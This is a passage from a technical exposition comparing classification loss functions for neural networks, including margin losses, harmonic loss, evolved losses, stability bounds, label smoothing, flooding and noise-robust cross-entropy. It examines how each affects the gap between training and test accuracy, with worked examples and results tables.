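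Their suggestion to combine the two losses has some support from speech and handwriting recognition, where Golik, Doetsch and Ney found in 2013 that starting training with cross-entropy and then switching to square loss could improve a network.

Janocha and Czarnecki compared a wider range of losses on MNIST and CIFAR-10 in *On Loss Functions for Deep Neural Networks in Classification* (2017), and concluded that losses other than cross-entropy are preferable for some applications. One of their candidates is the sum of absolute differences between the softmax probabilities and the target vector. The labelled class contributes $1-p_y$, and the other classes together contribute the same amount, so

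$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big|p_k - \mathbf{1}[k=y]\big| = 2(1-p_y).$$

If the network picked a class at random according to its probabilities, $1-p_y$ would be its chance of a mistake. This loss is therefore closer to the error rate than cross-entropy is, and it never exceeds 2. Its disadvantage is that training hardly corrects the worst mistakes, because the slope with respect to the labelled logit is $-2p_y(1-p_y)$. When the network gives the labelled class a probability of 0.001, the magnitude of the slope is about 0.002, compared with almost 1 for cross-entropy. Such weak correction helps if the label is wrong, but the network may underfit if the label is right.

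### Margin losses

A network trained with cross-entropy can have a low loss on an image that lies close to the boundary between two classes, as long as its logits are large. Large-margin softmax, which Liu, Wen and colleagues introduced in *Large-Margin Softmax Loss for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016), makes this harder. It starts from the fact that, without bias terms, each logit depends on two lengths and an angle:

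$$z_k = \lVert w_k\rVert\,\lVert x\rVert\cos\theta_k,$$

where $x$ is the output of the last hidden layer, $w_k$ contains the weights for class $k$, and $\theta_k$ is the angle between them. During training, the loss replaces $\cos\theta_y$ for the labelled class with a smaller value $\psi(\theta_y)$:

$$\ell = -\log\frac{e^{\lVert w_y\rVert\lVert x\rVert\psi(\theta_y)}}{e^{\lVert w_y\rVert\lVert x\rVert\psi(\theta_y)}+\sum_{k\neq y}e^{\lVert w_k\rVert\lVert x\rVert\cos\theta_k}}.$$

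For angles up to $180°/m$, $\psi(\theta)$ is $\cos(m\theta)$, and it keeps decreasing at larger angles. The whole number $m$ sets the margin, and $m=1$ gives ordinary cross-entropy.

Suppose there are two classes, the product of the lengths is 10 for both, and an image lies at 40° from its own class and 60° from the other. The ordinary logits are 7.7 and 5.0, so the prediction is right and the cross-entropy is 0.07. With $m=2$, the loss uses $\cos 80°$ instead of $\cos 40°$, which lowers the first logit to 1.7 and raises the loss to 3.3. Training keeps moving the image towards its own class until the angle is well below 30°, half the angle to the other class.

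Liu and colleagues tested the loss on small convolutional networks. Test error fell from about 0.4% to 0.3% on MNIST and from about 9% to 7.6% on CIFAR-10 without augmentation. The MNIST difference is only about ten images, but the CIFAR-10 difference is several standard errors. If both CIFAR-10 networks fitted all their training labels, as networks of this kind usually can, the gap between training and test accuracy shrank by about 1.5 points, entirely because test accuracy rose.

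Large-margin softmax doesn't stop the logits from growing. When every training image satisfies the margin, longer vectors still lower the loss, so the test loss can rise just as it can with cross-entropy. Large-margin softmax also makes the accuracy gap easy to mismeasure. In the example above, the network classifies the image correctly, but a program that computes training accuracy from the modified logits would count it as a mistake. Test accuracy uses the ordinary logits, so the gap would look too small unless training accuracy used them too.

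### Harmonic loss

Harmonic loss changes how the network computes its probabilities. Baek, Liu and colleagues introduced it in *Harmonic Loss Trains Interpretable AI Models* (2025). Each class has a centre $w_k$ in the space of the last hidden layer, and the probability of a class depends on the distance $d_k = \lVert x - w_k\rVert$ to that centre:

$$p_k = \frac{d_k^{-n}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} d_j^{-n}}, \qquad \ell = -\log p_y.$$

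The exponent $n$ sets how quickly probability falls with distance. With $n=2$ and distances of 1, 2 and 3 to three class centres, the nearest class gets a probability of 0.73. Doubling every distance doesn't change the probabilities, so the network can't lower its loss by scaling everything up, as it can with cross-entropy. The loss reaches zero when the image's representation lies exactly on the centre of its class, which can happen with finite weights.

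A finite optimum does not limit the test loss, however. Suppose training has moved the training images very close to their centres, and the network places a test image close to the wrong one. Its loss is then about

$$n\log\frac{d_y}{d_{\text{wrong}}},$$

which grows without limit as the distance to the wrong centre approaches zero. A network trained with harmonic loss can thus still become overconfident in its mistakes, and its loss gap can grow while accuracy stays the same.

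The main vision experiment of Baek and colleagues used a single-layer network on MNIST. The weights for each class looked like an image of the digit, as one would expect of a class centre. This supports their claim about interpretability, but a single layer can't fit every MNIST label, so the experiment isn't informative about networks that memorise. Their results on small algorithmic tasks, such as modular addition, are more relevant to the gap. Networks trained with cross-entropy on these tasks sometimes fit the training set long before test accuracy rises, and harmonic loss shortened this delay. The benefit may not carry over to CIFAR-10, because photographs lack the exact rule that a network can discover in an algorithmic task.

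### Losses found by automated search

Instead of designing a loss by hand, researchers can let a program try many formulas and keep those that give the best validation accuracy. One such search found a loss that its discoverers call Baikal, after the shape of its graph. Gonzalez, Qiu and Miikkulainen (2020), in *Effective Regularization Through Evolutionary Loss-Function Metalearning*, analyse why it might work. In terms of the softmax probabilities, the loss is

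$$\ell_{\text{Baikal}} = \frac{1}{K}\Big(\frac{1}{p_y} - \sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k\Big).$$

Unlike cross-entropy, this loss includes the logarithms of all the probabilities, so it becomes very large if any class has a probability close to zero. With two classes, the loss is proportional to $1/p - \log p - \log(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the labelled class. Setting the derivative to zero gives $2p^2 = 1$, so the minimum is at $p \approx 0.71$. Raising the network's confidence in the right answer from 71% to 99% nearly doubles the loss. With $K$ classes, the minimum is at $p = 1/\sqrt{K}$. For the ten classes of CIFAR-10, this gives 32% for the labelled class and 7.6% for each of the others. The network still predicts the right class, but with far less confidence than cross-entropy would produce.

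A later method, TaylorGLO, searches over polynomials. With $t_k = 1$ for the labelled class and 0 for the others, its candidates have the form

$$\begin{aligned}\ell = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[&\omega_2 u_k + \tfrac12\omega_3 u_k^2 + \tfrac16\omega_4 u_k^3\\ &+ \omega_5 v_k u_k + \tfrac12\omega_6 v_k u_k^2 + \tfrac12\omega_7 v_k^2 u_k\Big],\end{aligned}$$

where $u_k = p_k-\omega_1$ and $v_k = t_k-\omega_0$. An evolutionary algorithm varies the eight parameters $\omega_0,\dots,\omega_7$, trains a network for a short time with each candidate loss, and concentrates the search around the candidates with the best validation accuracy.

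Gonzalez and colleagues attribute the success of these losses to a balance between a pull towards zero error and a push away from it. One example is a loss that TaylorGLO found for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. At the start of training, when every class has a probability of about 10%, its gradient pushes all ten probabilities down, the wrong ones with a strength of about 387 and the right one with about 386. The probabilities must sum to 1, so only the difference matters, and the right class gains. When the network is almost certain of the right answer, the strengths are about 374 for the wrong classes and 515 for the right one, so the right class loses probability.

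They also tracked 500 randomly chosen training images per epoch in real training runs. Cross-entropy pulled every image towards full confidence throughout. The TaylorGLO loss pulled harder at first, but later pushed most of the images away from full confidence. For Baikal, they prove that the weights cannot settle where the training error is zero.

"Zero training error" here means that the probabilities equal their targets exactly, not that every prediction is right. A network can classify all its training images correctly while giving the right class a probability of 32%. The push away from zero error therefore limits the network's confidence, which limits its loss on test images it gets wrong, but does not directly prevent it from memorising labels. Gonzalez and colleagues report that searched losses improved test accuracy on several networks. If those networks still fitted all their training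 labels, their accuracy gaps shrank by as much as their test accuracy rose.

A loss that beats cross-entropy on one network may do worse than cross-entropy on another. Morgan and Hougen (2024), in *Neural Loss Function Evolution for Large-Scale Image Classifier Convolutional Neural Networks*, first searched for losses on a convolutional network with only 14,000 weights. Over 30 runs, the best loss averaged 58.8% validation accuracy on that network, compared with 58.5% for cross-entropy. On EfficientNetV2-Small, which has 20 million weights, the same loss reached 94.5% test accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.8% for cross-entropy.

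They then repeated the search using short training runs of the large network and kept three losses, which they call NeuroLoss. The table shows CIFAR-10 test accuracy for two of them. The figures for DavidNet, a small residual network, are averages of 30 runs, and the others are averages of five.

| Network | Cross-entropy | NeuroLoss1 | NeuroLoss3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetV2-Small | 95.83% | 95.95% | 95.82% |
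| Wide ResNet | 95.67% | 95.86% | 95.76% |
| SE-ResNeXt | 95.22% | 95.83% | 95.79% |
| DavidNet | 93.76% | 94.04% | 94.01% |

The improvements are small, but with 30 runs each, the differences for DavidNet are unlikely to be due to the random seeds. Better test accuracy could account for at most 0.6 points of any reduction in the gap.

NeuroLoss3 is very different from Baikal. Apart from tiny constants, it depends only on the probability of the labelled class:

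$$\ell \approx -\log p_y + \tfrac12\log(1+p_y^2) - p_y.$$

This loss is cross-entropy with two mild corrections, and it keeps falling almost until the network is certain. Morgan and Hougen put the minimum of all three NeuroLoss functions at a probability of 0.99998 in a two-class example, compared with 0.71 for Baikal. So a loss found by search can beat cross-entropy without strongly pushing the network away from full confidence. Morgan and Hougen suggest the gentler slope of their losses may help, but say the exact reason is unknown.

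### What stability theory predicts

Some researchers have tried to derive from theory which losses should lead to smaller gaps. The main idea is algorithmic stability, which measures how much the trained network depends on any single training example. Suppose we replace one of the $N$ training examples with a new one and train again with the same starting weights and example order. If this changes the loss on any given input by at most $\beta$, averaged over the random orders, the training algorithm is uniformly stable with constant $\beta$.

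Stability limits the loss gap because the second network was not trained on the example that was replaced. Its loss on that example, averaged over the random orders, differs by at most $\beta$ from the first network's. The same is true of every training example, so the expected difference between loss on unseen data and loss on training data is also at most $\beta$.

The steepness of the loss affects $\beta$ twice. Let $\gamma$ be its Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a change in the network's output can change the loss. For stochastic gradient descent with one example per step, the argument is:

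1. With probability $1-1/N$, a step uses an example that both training sets share. If the loss is convex and smooth and the steps are small, such a step does not move the two sets of weights further apart.
2. With probability $1/N$, the step uses the replaced example. Each network then moves by at most $\eta_t\gamma$, where $\eta_t$ is the learning rate, so the distance between them grows by at most $2\eta_t\gamma$.
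3. After $T$ steps, the expected distance is at most $\frac{2\gamma}{N}\sum_t\eta_t$. Multiplying by $\gamma$ converts this into a difference in loss.

The result is

$$\beta \le \frac{2\gamma^2}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\eta_t.$$

Akbari, Awais and colleagues (2021), in *How Does Loss Function Affect Generalization Performance of Deep Learning?*, turned this approach into a bound on the loss gap of a single trained network. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

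$$\text{gap} \le L\sqrt{\frac{r}{2N}} + 2A\gamma^2\left(\frac1N+\sqrt{\frac{2r}{N}}+2\sqrt{\frac{r}{T}}\right),$$

where $L$ is the largest value that the loss can take, $A$ is the sum of the learning rates over all $T$ steps, and $r = \log(2/\delta)$. The bound grows with the steepness and the maximum of the loss. Akbari and colleagues used it to design a loss for estimating people's ages from photographs. Lashkari and Gheibi (2023), in *Lipschitzness Effect of a Loss Function on Generalization Performance*, derived similar bounds for the optimisers Adam and AdamW.

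In a second paper, *Reduced Jeffries-Matusita distance* (Lashkari and Gheibi, 2024), they used the theory to choose a replacement for cross-entropy:

$$\ell_{\text{RJM}} = 1-\sqrt{p_y}.$$

This loss never exceeds 1, while cross-entropy has no maximum. Its slope with respect to the probability is $1/(2\sqrt{p_y})$, compared with $1/p_y$ for cross-entropy. Both slopes grow without bound as $p_y$ approaches zero, so neither loss has a finite $\gamma$ unless the probabilities have a lower limit. With a lower limit of $10^{-10}$, the steepest slope is 10 billion for cross-entropy and 50,000 for the new loss.

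#### The size of the bounds

An upper bound guarantees only that the gap is no larger than a certain value. A loss with a higher bound doesn't necessarily have a larger gap, because the actual gaps may both be far below their bounds. Here they are very far below, because the Adam bound divides by a constant $c$, which in the proof is the $10^{-8}$ that Adam adds to avoid dividing by zero. Lashkari and Gheibi tested their loss on 10,000 training images with batches of 64, an initial learning rate of $10^{-4}$ and 20 epochs. For these settings and a confidence of 95%, the bound is about 100 million times $\gamma^2$. The slope of the new loss is at least 0.5 everywhere, so the bound is at least 25 million, for a loss gap that cannot exceed 1.

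The proofs also make assumptions that deep networks do not satisfy. The first step of the argument above requires the loss to be convex in the weights, which it generally is not for a network with several layers. The proof for Adam treats each output as a weighted sum of the inputs, as in a linear model.

The bounds still help identify what can affect stability. They suggest that more training examples, fewer steps and lower learning rates make the network depend less on each example. These predictions are plausible, but each has to be checked by experiment.

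#### Why a lower bound may not mean a better classifier

A comparison of bounds for different losses partly reflects the scale of each loss. If we divide a loss by ten and multiply the learning rate by ten, gradient descent produces exactly the same weights, and so the same accuracy gap. But $\gamma$, $L$, the loss gap and Akbari and colleagues' bound all become ten times smaller.

Lashkari and Gheibi faced a version of this trade-off when they tested the age-estimation loss. The network underfitted at the learning rate they used for the standard loss, so they trained it at five times that rate. The bounds grow with both the learning rate and steepness, so the higher rate cancels part of the theoretical advantage. Their training and test photographs also came from different collections, so the measured gaps include the effect of distribution shift.

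The same problem affects experiments that compare loss gaps. The earlier network, which classifies all training points and 90% of test points correctly, always with a margin of 6, has a cross-entropy gap of 0.60. Its gap under $1-\sqrt{p_y}$ is only 0.09, because that loss is at most 1 for each mistake. Lashkari and Gheibi found smaller loss gaps when they trained with the new loss, but they measured each network with the loss it was trained on, so at least part of the difference would be expected even if the networks were identical.

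Their accuracy results are a fairer comparison. They trained new final layers for two existing networks to classify photographs of natural and urban scenes, and tested the networks on 3,000 images.

| Network and optimiser | Test accuracy, cross-entropy | Test accuracy, $1-\sqrt{p_y}$ |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Adam | 93.03% | 93.33% |
| ResNet-50, AdamW | 92.40% | 93.27% |
| VGG16, gradient descent | 79.55% | 79.65% |

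The new loss does better in every row, but each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.5 points for ResNet-50 and 0.7 for VGG16. Only the AdamW difference is larger than its standard error, and it too could be due to chance. On a dataset of scientific articles with only 120 training examples, three other networks gained 0.3 to 0.6 points, but with 1,000 test examples the standard error was about 1.5 points. Lashkari and Gheibi acknowledge that their bounds do not directly cover accuracy and propose bounding the accuracy gap itself as future work.

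## Objectives that limit confidence or discount wrong labels

Cross-entropy keeps falling as the probability of the labelled class approaches 1, even if the label is wrong. Several objectives modify cross-entropy to reduce this effect. Label smoothing and flooding stop the network from becoming increasingly confident, and generalised cross-entropy gives less weight to labels to which the network assigns a low probability.

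### Label smoothing

Label smoothing moves a small share $\alpha$ of the target from the labelled class to all $K$ classes equally:

$$s_k = (1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{1}[k=y] + \frac{\alpha}{K}.$$

With ten classes and $\alpha = 0.1$, the target is 0.91 for the labelled class and 0.01 for each of the others. The derivative of the loss with respect to a logit becomes $p_k - s_k$, which is zero when the probabilities equal the smoothed targets. The ratio of two softmax probabilities is the exponential of the difference between their logits, so the loss is lowest when the labelled class's logit exceeds each of the others by $\log(0.91/0.01) = \log 91$, or about 4.5. With ordinary targets, no finite difference minimizes the loss, which keeps falling as the difference grows.

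Label smoothing limits the loss gap but not the accuracy gap. Suppose a network outputs exactly the smoothed target probabilities on all training images and 90% of test images, but gives a wrong class 0.91 on the remaining 10%. Its ordinary cross-entropy is 0.09 on each correct image and 4.6 on each mistake, so the loss gap is 0.45 and stays there. The accuracy gap is 10 points, as it would be without smoothing. The smoothed loss never falls below 0.50, even with a perfect fit, so a program that subtracts the smoothed training loss from the ordinary test loss would show a gap of only 0.05.

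Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019) found in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* that smoothing with $\alpha = 0.1$ hardly changed the accuracy of three image classifiers.

| Network and data | Accuracy, ordinary targets | Accuracy, smoothed targets |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 86.8% | 86.7% |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-100 | 72.1% | 72.7% |
| Inception-v4, ImageNet | 80.9% | 80.9% |

Calibration improved much more. On CIFAR-100, the calibration error of ResNet-56 fell from 15.0% to 2.4% with $\alpha = 0.05$, about as much as with temperature scaling. The best amount of smoothing for accuracy depends on the network. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-56 kept improving up to $\alpha = 0.6$, where the target is only 0.46 for the correct class and 0.06 for each of the others, while AlexNet became slightly less accurate.

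Label smoothing also removes information from a network's outputs. Müller and colleagues trained small networks to reproduce the output probabilities of larger ones, a technique called distillation. On MNIST, a large network trained with dropout had a test error of 0.67%, and the small network distilled from it had 0.74%. With label smoothing instead of dropout, the large network's error fell to 0.59%, but the small network's rose to 0.91%. The smoothed targets treat all wrong classes alike, so the large network's outputs no longer show which other digits an image resembles. *Label Smoothing++* (Chhabra, Venkateswara and Li, 2025) aims to keep this information by fixing the target for the labelled class and letting the network learn the targets for the others.

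#### Smoothing on misclassified images

More recent work found a flaw in how smoothing treats training images that the network gets wrong. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MaxSup*, show that label smoothing is the same as adding a penalty to ordinary cross-entropy:

$$\alpha\Big(z_y - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} z_k\Big).$$

The penalty lowers the logit of the labelled class. This reduces overconfidence when that logit is the largest, but when another class has the largest logit, it makes the network's mistake harder to correct. Zhou and colleagues therefore penalise the largest logit, whichever class it belongs to.

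Suppose a network outputs logits of 2 for dog, 1 for cat and 0 for ship when given a picture of a cat. Ordinary cross-entropy pulls the cat's logit up with a strength of 0.76. Label smoothing with $\alpha = 0.1$ reduces this to 0.69, so it still corrects the mistake, but more slowly. The alternative penalty increases the strength to 0.79.

Zhou and colleagues tested the two parts of the penalty separately by training a small vision transformer on ImageNet. Accuracy was 74.2% with ordinary cross-entropy and 75.9% with label smoothing. It was 73.6% with only the part that acts on logits above the labelled one, 76.0% with only the other part, and 76.1% with the alternative penalty. Each figure has a standard error of about 0.2 points, so smoothing clearly helps, but it is unclear whether the alternative improves on it. The harmful part, which acts on logits above the labelled one, is zero for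 images the network classifies correctly, so it should matter less for networks that soon fit all their training labels, as many do on CIFAR-10.

### Flooding

Flooding sets a minimum for the training loss. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2020), in *Do We Need Zero Training Loss After Achieving Zero Training Error?*, replace the loss $L$ with

$$\tilde{L} = |L - b| + b,$$

where $b$ is a small number called the flood level. Above $b$, the two losses are equal and training proceeds as usual. Below $b$, the gradient changes sign, so the next step raises the loss. If $b$ is 0.05 and the loss on a batch has dropped to 0.03, gradient descent on $\tilde{L}$ moves the weights uphill on $L$. The training loss then hovers around the flood level while the weights keep moving.

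Ishida and colleagues used validation accuracy to choose the flood level, from the range 0 to 0.10. The table shows test accuracy at the end of training, without early stopping. Kuzushiji-MNIST contains handwritten Japanese characters.

| Network and data | Without flooding | With flooding |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.45% | 98.76% |
| Fully connected, Kuzushiji-MNIST | 92.27% | 93.15% |
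| ResNet-18, house numbers | 92.38% | 92.78% |
| ResNet-44, CIFAR-10 | 75.38% | 75.31% |
| ResNet-44, CIFAR-10, with augmentation and a falling learning rate | 88.05% | 89.61% |
| ResNet-44, CIFAR-100 | 46.00% | 45.83% |
| ResNet-44, CIFAR-100, with augmentation and a falling learning rate | 63.38% | 63.70% |

The largest gain, 1.6 points on CIFAR-10, is several times the standard error of either accuracy, although part of it could come from the random seeds. The other three CIFAR differences are smaller than one standard error.

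Flooding changes the training loss, but it need not change training accuracy. A network that gives every label a probability of about 95% has an average loss of 0.05 and makes no mistakes. With the same average loss, up to 7% of the images could be misclassified, because the labelled class of a misclassified image has a probability of at most one half, which gives a loss of at least $\log 2$, or 0.69. Ishida and colleagues found that training accuracy was often still 100% at the chosen flood level and fell only at higher levels. If the CIFAR-10 network with augmentation still fitted every label, flooding cut its gap from 12.0 to 10.4 points.

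The loss gap is a poorer measure of the benefit, because raising the training loss from 0 to 0.05 reduces the gap by 0.05 even if the test loss stays the same. In most of the experiments, though, the test loss also fell, often after an earlier rise.

Ishida and colleagues also prove that, for a fixed network, $\tilde{L}$ estimates the expected loss more accurately on average than $L$ does, provided that $b$ is below the expected loss and $L$ sometimes falls below $b$. When $L$ is below $b$, flooding replaces it with $2b - L$, which is closer to the expected loss. But the proof does not cover a network trained on the examples used to compute $L$, so it does not guarantee that flooding improves accuracy.

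Flooding helped more when some labels were wrong. In one experiment, Ishida and colleagues trained fully connected networks to separate two overlapping clouds of points, using 100 examples with 10% of the labels flipped. Flooding raised accuracy from 78.4% to 83.6%, while early stopping alone gave 81.1%. The average flood level they chose rose from 0.17 with 1% flipped labels to 0.32 with 10%. This makes sense, because if 10% of the labels in a two-class task are wrong at random, no classifier can have an expected cross-entropy below 0.33 on new data with the same noise, and a network can bring its training loss near zero only by memorising the errors.

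### Giving less weight to implausible labels

Wrong labels have a strong influence under cross-entropy because the gradient on the labelled logit has magnitude $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives the labelled class. If a picture of a cat is labelled "truck" and the network gives "truck" a probability of 0.01, the magnitude is 0.99. For a correctly labelled image with $p = 0.95$, it is 0.05, so the mislabelled image has about as much influence as 20 such images. Once the network has learned most of the correct labels, the wrong ones dominate the gradient, and a large enough network eventually fits them, as it can fit entirely random labels.

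Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, proposed a loss that weakens this pull:

$$\ell_q = \frac{1-p^q}{q}, \qquad 0 < q \le 1.$$

The derivative of this loss with respect to $p$ is $-p^{q-1}$, and the derivative of cross-entropy is $-1/p$, so the gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by $p^q$. For the mislabelled cat and $q = 0.7$, this factor is $0.01^{0.7}$, or about 4%. As $q$ approaches zero, the factor approaches 1 and the loss becomes cross-entropy. At $q = 1$, the loss is $1-p$, which is half the sum of absolute differences described earlier. Researchers usually call this loss mean absolute error.

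| Probability of the labelled class | Pull, cross-entropy | Pull, $q = 0.7$ | Pull, mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.039 | 0.010 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.048 | 0.048 |

With $q = 0.7$, the mislabelled image has slightly less influence than the well-fitted one. The images the network is unsure about now have the most influence.

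#### Why mean absolute error tolerates noise in theory

Mean absolute error has another theoretical advantage. For any prediction, its values for the $K$ possible labels add up to $K-1$, because the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a share $\eta$ of labels is wrong, spread evenly over the other classes. An image whose true class has the loss $\ell$ then has an expected loss of

$$(1-\eta)\,\ell + \frac{\eta}{K-1}\big(K-1-\ell\big) = \Big(1-\frac{\eta K}{K-1}\Big)\ell + \eta.$$

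This is the original loss multiplied by a constant, plus another constant. If the first constant is positive, which for ten classes means fewer than 90% of labels are wrong, the same classifier minimizes the expected loss with and without noise. Zhang and Sabuncu credit this result to Ghosh and colleagues.

The result is about expected loss over the whole distribution and does not rule out memorising a finite training set. A network that fits all its noisy labels with certainty has a training mean absolute error of zero, lower than that of a network that predicts the true classes. In practice, mean absolute error protects against noisy labels only if training does not reach such a fit.

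#### Results on noisy CIFAR-10

Zhang and Sabuncu replaced part of CIFAR-10's training and validation labels with random ones but kept the true test labels. They trained a ResNet-34 five times with each loss and used the epoch with the best validation accuracy.

| Share of labels replaced | Cross-entropy | Generalised cross-entropy, $q = 0.7$ | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 87.0% | 89.8% | 83.7% |
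| 40% | 81.9% | 87.1% | 67.0% |
| 60% | 74.1% | 82.5% | 64.2% |
| 80% | 53.8% | 64.1% | 38.6% |

Generalised cross-entropy outperformed cross-entropy by much more than the results varied between runs. Mean absolute error did worst at every noise level, despite its theoretical advantage.

Generalised cross-entropy can delay the memorising of wrong labels without preventing it. In another experiment with 40% noise, Zhang and Sabuncu trained a smaller convolutional network without augmentation and measured its accuracy after the hundredth epoch instead of at its best epoch. Generalised cross-entropy reached only 64.8%, compared with 62.4% for cross-entropy in an earlier study with the same set-up. A stricter version reached 79.1%. Every ten epochs, it drops the images whose labels the network gives a probability below one half.

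The method also depends on the network giving wrong labels a low probability. When Zhang and Sabuncu replaced labels with those of similar classes instead, for example by swapping 40% of the labels between cats and dogs, generalised cross-entropy scored 76.7% and cross-entropy 80.1%. They suggest that the network may have become confident in some of the wrong labels, in which case $p^q$ would hardly reduce their weight.

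Label smoothing discounts wrong labels much less. For the mislabelled cat, smoothing with $\alpha = 0.1$ only lowers the pull from 0.99 to 0.90. But its targets of 0.91 and 0.01 are the right probabilities if 9% of labels are wrong at random, which is some reason to expect it to help with noise. *An Investigation of how Label Smoothing Affects Generalization* (Chen, Ziyin and colleagues, 2020) develops a theory in which smoothing helps when some training labels are wrong, and in which there is a best amount of smoothing. The survey *Regularisation in neural networks* (Opperman, Bosman and Malan, 2026) cites several studies that found smoothing made networks more robust to wrong labels. But less memorising does not always mean better predictions. *Memorization in Graph Neural Networks* (2025), which studies networks that learn from linked items instead of images, reports that smoothing lowered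 both memorisation and test accuracy.

### The cost of discounting labels

Wrong labels and correct labels that a network has not learned yet can both have low predicted probability, so a loss that discounts one also discounts the other. At the start of training, every class has a probability of about $1/K$, so mean absolute error scales the cross-entropy gradient to about 10% of its size on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100. This makes underfitting more likely with more classes.

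*Cross-Entropy Loss Functions* (2023) compares losses from this family on the original labels, using a ResNet-34 trained for 200 epochs, with three runs per loss. Zhong (2025), in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, includes the same comparison. The table shows test accuracy.

| Loss | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 92.59% | 70.93% |
| Generalised cross-entropy, $q = 0.5$ | 92.03% | 69.87% |
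| Mean absolute error | 90.35% | 8.99% |

Generalised cross-entropy lowers accuracy by about 1 point or less on clean labels, but mean absolute error fails almost completely on CIFAR-100. These are the best results from three learning rates between 0.01 and 1, so raising the rate within that range did not make up for the smaller gradient of mean absolute error. Longer training did not solve the problem either. Zhang and Sabuncu trained a ResNet on CIFAR-100 with mean absolute error for 2,000 epochs, and its test accuracy never exceeded 38.3%, whereas with cross-entropy it reached 39.9% after seven epochs.

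Test accuracy alone can't distinguish underfitting from overfitting, but training accuracy gives some evidence of underfitting here. *Evaluating the Impact of Loss Function Variation in Deep Learning for Classification* (2022) cites a modified mean absolute error that raised training accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 18.8%, so the plain version had left many training images unlearned. A network that gets 9% of CIFAR-100's test images right probably gets few of its training images right either. Its accuracy gap would be small because, like the always-"cat" network, it does poorly on both sets.

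#### A convex version

Bondugula, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026), in *Minimax Generalized Cross-Entropy*, attribute the underfitting to the shape of the loss. Generalised cross-entropy is not a convex function of the logits, because its slope flattens out when the labelled class has a very low logit. They keep the formula for the loss in terms of probabilities but replace softmax. With $\beta = 1/q$, the new probabilities are

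$$h_k = \Big(\frac{z_k+\varphi}{\beta}+1\Big)_+^{\beta},$$

where the subscript $+$ means that negative values become zero, and the program finds the number $\varphi$ that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training then minimises $-z_y-\varphi$, which is convex in the logits. As $\beta$ grows, this approaches ordinary cross-entropy with softmax.

Unlike softmax, the new function can give a class a probability of exactly zero. If the labelled logit exceeds all others by at least $\beta$, the labelled class gets a probability of 1, and both the loss and its gradient are zero. With $\beta = 1.4$, a setting close to $q = 0.7$, a correctly classified image stops contributing to the gradient once its margin reaches 1.4. Because the loss is convex, an image's gradient cannot shrink as its labelled logit falls, so the loss does not discount implausible labels as the original version does.

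Bondugula and colleagues compared the losses over five runs, choosing $\beta$ by validation accuracy. Their mean absolute error is also a convex version.

| Data and share of noisy labels | Cross-entropy | Generalised cross-entropy | Convex version | Convex mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, none | 90.8% | 90.6% | 91.0% | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 40% | 77.3% | 83.8% | 83.5% | 82.6% |
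| CIFAR-100, none | 64.7% | 64.8% | 64.4% | 62.2% |
| CIFAR-100, 20% | 52.5% | 56.7% | 58.9% | 57.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 40% | 42.3% | 51.4% | 52.7% | 42.0% |

On CIFAR-10, the convex and original versions are roughly tied. On noisy CIFAR-100, the convex version is 1 to 2 points better, and with $\beta = 1.4$ it also learned faster. The difference is clearest for mean absolute error, whose convex form reached 62% accuracy on clean CIFAR-100. The training settings differ from those behind the 9% result, but the contrast supports the view that ordinary mean absolute error fails on CIFAR-100 because it is hard to optimise.

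### How wrong training labels can make the gap negative

If only the training labels contain errors, a good network can have a large negative accuracy gap. Training accuracy counts a prediction as wrong whenever it differs from the given label, even if the prediction is right and the label is not. Suppose that a share $\eta$ of the training labels is wrong, spread evenly over the other classes, and that a network predicts the true class with probability $a$ on both training and test images. It has memorised nothing. Its training accuracy is then

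$$a(1-\eta) + (1-a)\frac{\eta}{K-1},$$

where the second term counts mistakes that happen to match a wrong label. Subtracting the test accuracy $a$ gives

$$\text{gap} = -\eta\Big(a - \frac{1-a}{K-1}\Big).$$

Among networks that memorise nothing, those with higher test accuracy have more negative gaps. With ten classes and 40% wrong labels, one with $a = 87\%$ has a training accuracy of 53% and a gap of −34 points. Generalised cross-entropy reached about 87% test accuracy at that noise level. A perfect classifier would have a gap of −40 points, and one that guessed at random would have none.

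Memorising wrong labels raises training accuracy and usually lowers test accuracy, which increases the gap. The hypothetical networks below are all trained on CIFAR-10 with 40% wrong labels and tested on a clean test set.

| Network | Training accuracy on the given labels | Test accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "cat" | 10% | 10% | 0 points |
| Learns the classes and memorises nothing | 53% | 87% | −34 points |
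| Memorises some of the wrong labels | 75% | 75% | 0 points |
| Fits every label | 100% | 62% | 38 points |

A useless network can therefore have a gap of zero, and so can one that is halfway through memorising the wrong labels in its training set. Choosing the network with the gap closest to zero would miss the best one. If the gap is still clearly negative after training accuracy is recomputed in evaluation mode, wrong training labels are another possible cause.

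If the test labels have the same kind of errors, the gaps are no longer negative, as in the earlier lookup table example. The network that memorises nothing then has no gap, and the one that fits every label has a gap of about 61 points.

Held-out labels can still be used to compare networks when some of the labels are wrong. If the errors are spread evenly across the other classes, accuracy measured on the noisy labels rises linearly with true accuracy. With ten classes and 40% wrong labels, each point of true accuracy adds 0.56 points to the measured accuracy. Zhang and Sabuncu could therefore reasonably choose their epochs with noisy validation labels, but small differences between networks are harder to detect than they would be with clean labels.

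## Whether the loss itself causes the difference

Switching to a new loss function usually also changes how training proceeds, even when the other settings stay the same. Training may take larger or smaller steps, reach a given training accuracy sooner or later, or respond more strongly to weight decay. Each of these can change the accuracy gap by itself, so a smaller gap under a new loss is only weak evidence that the loss itself reduces overfitting.

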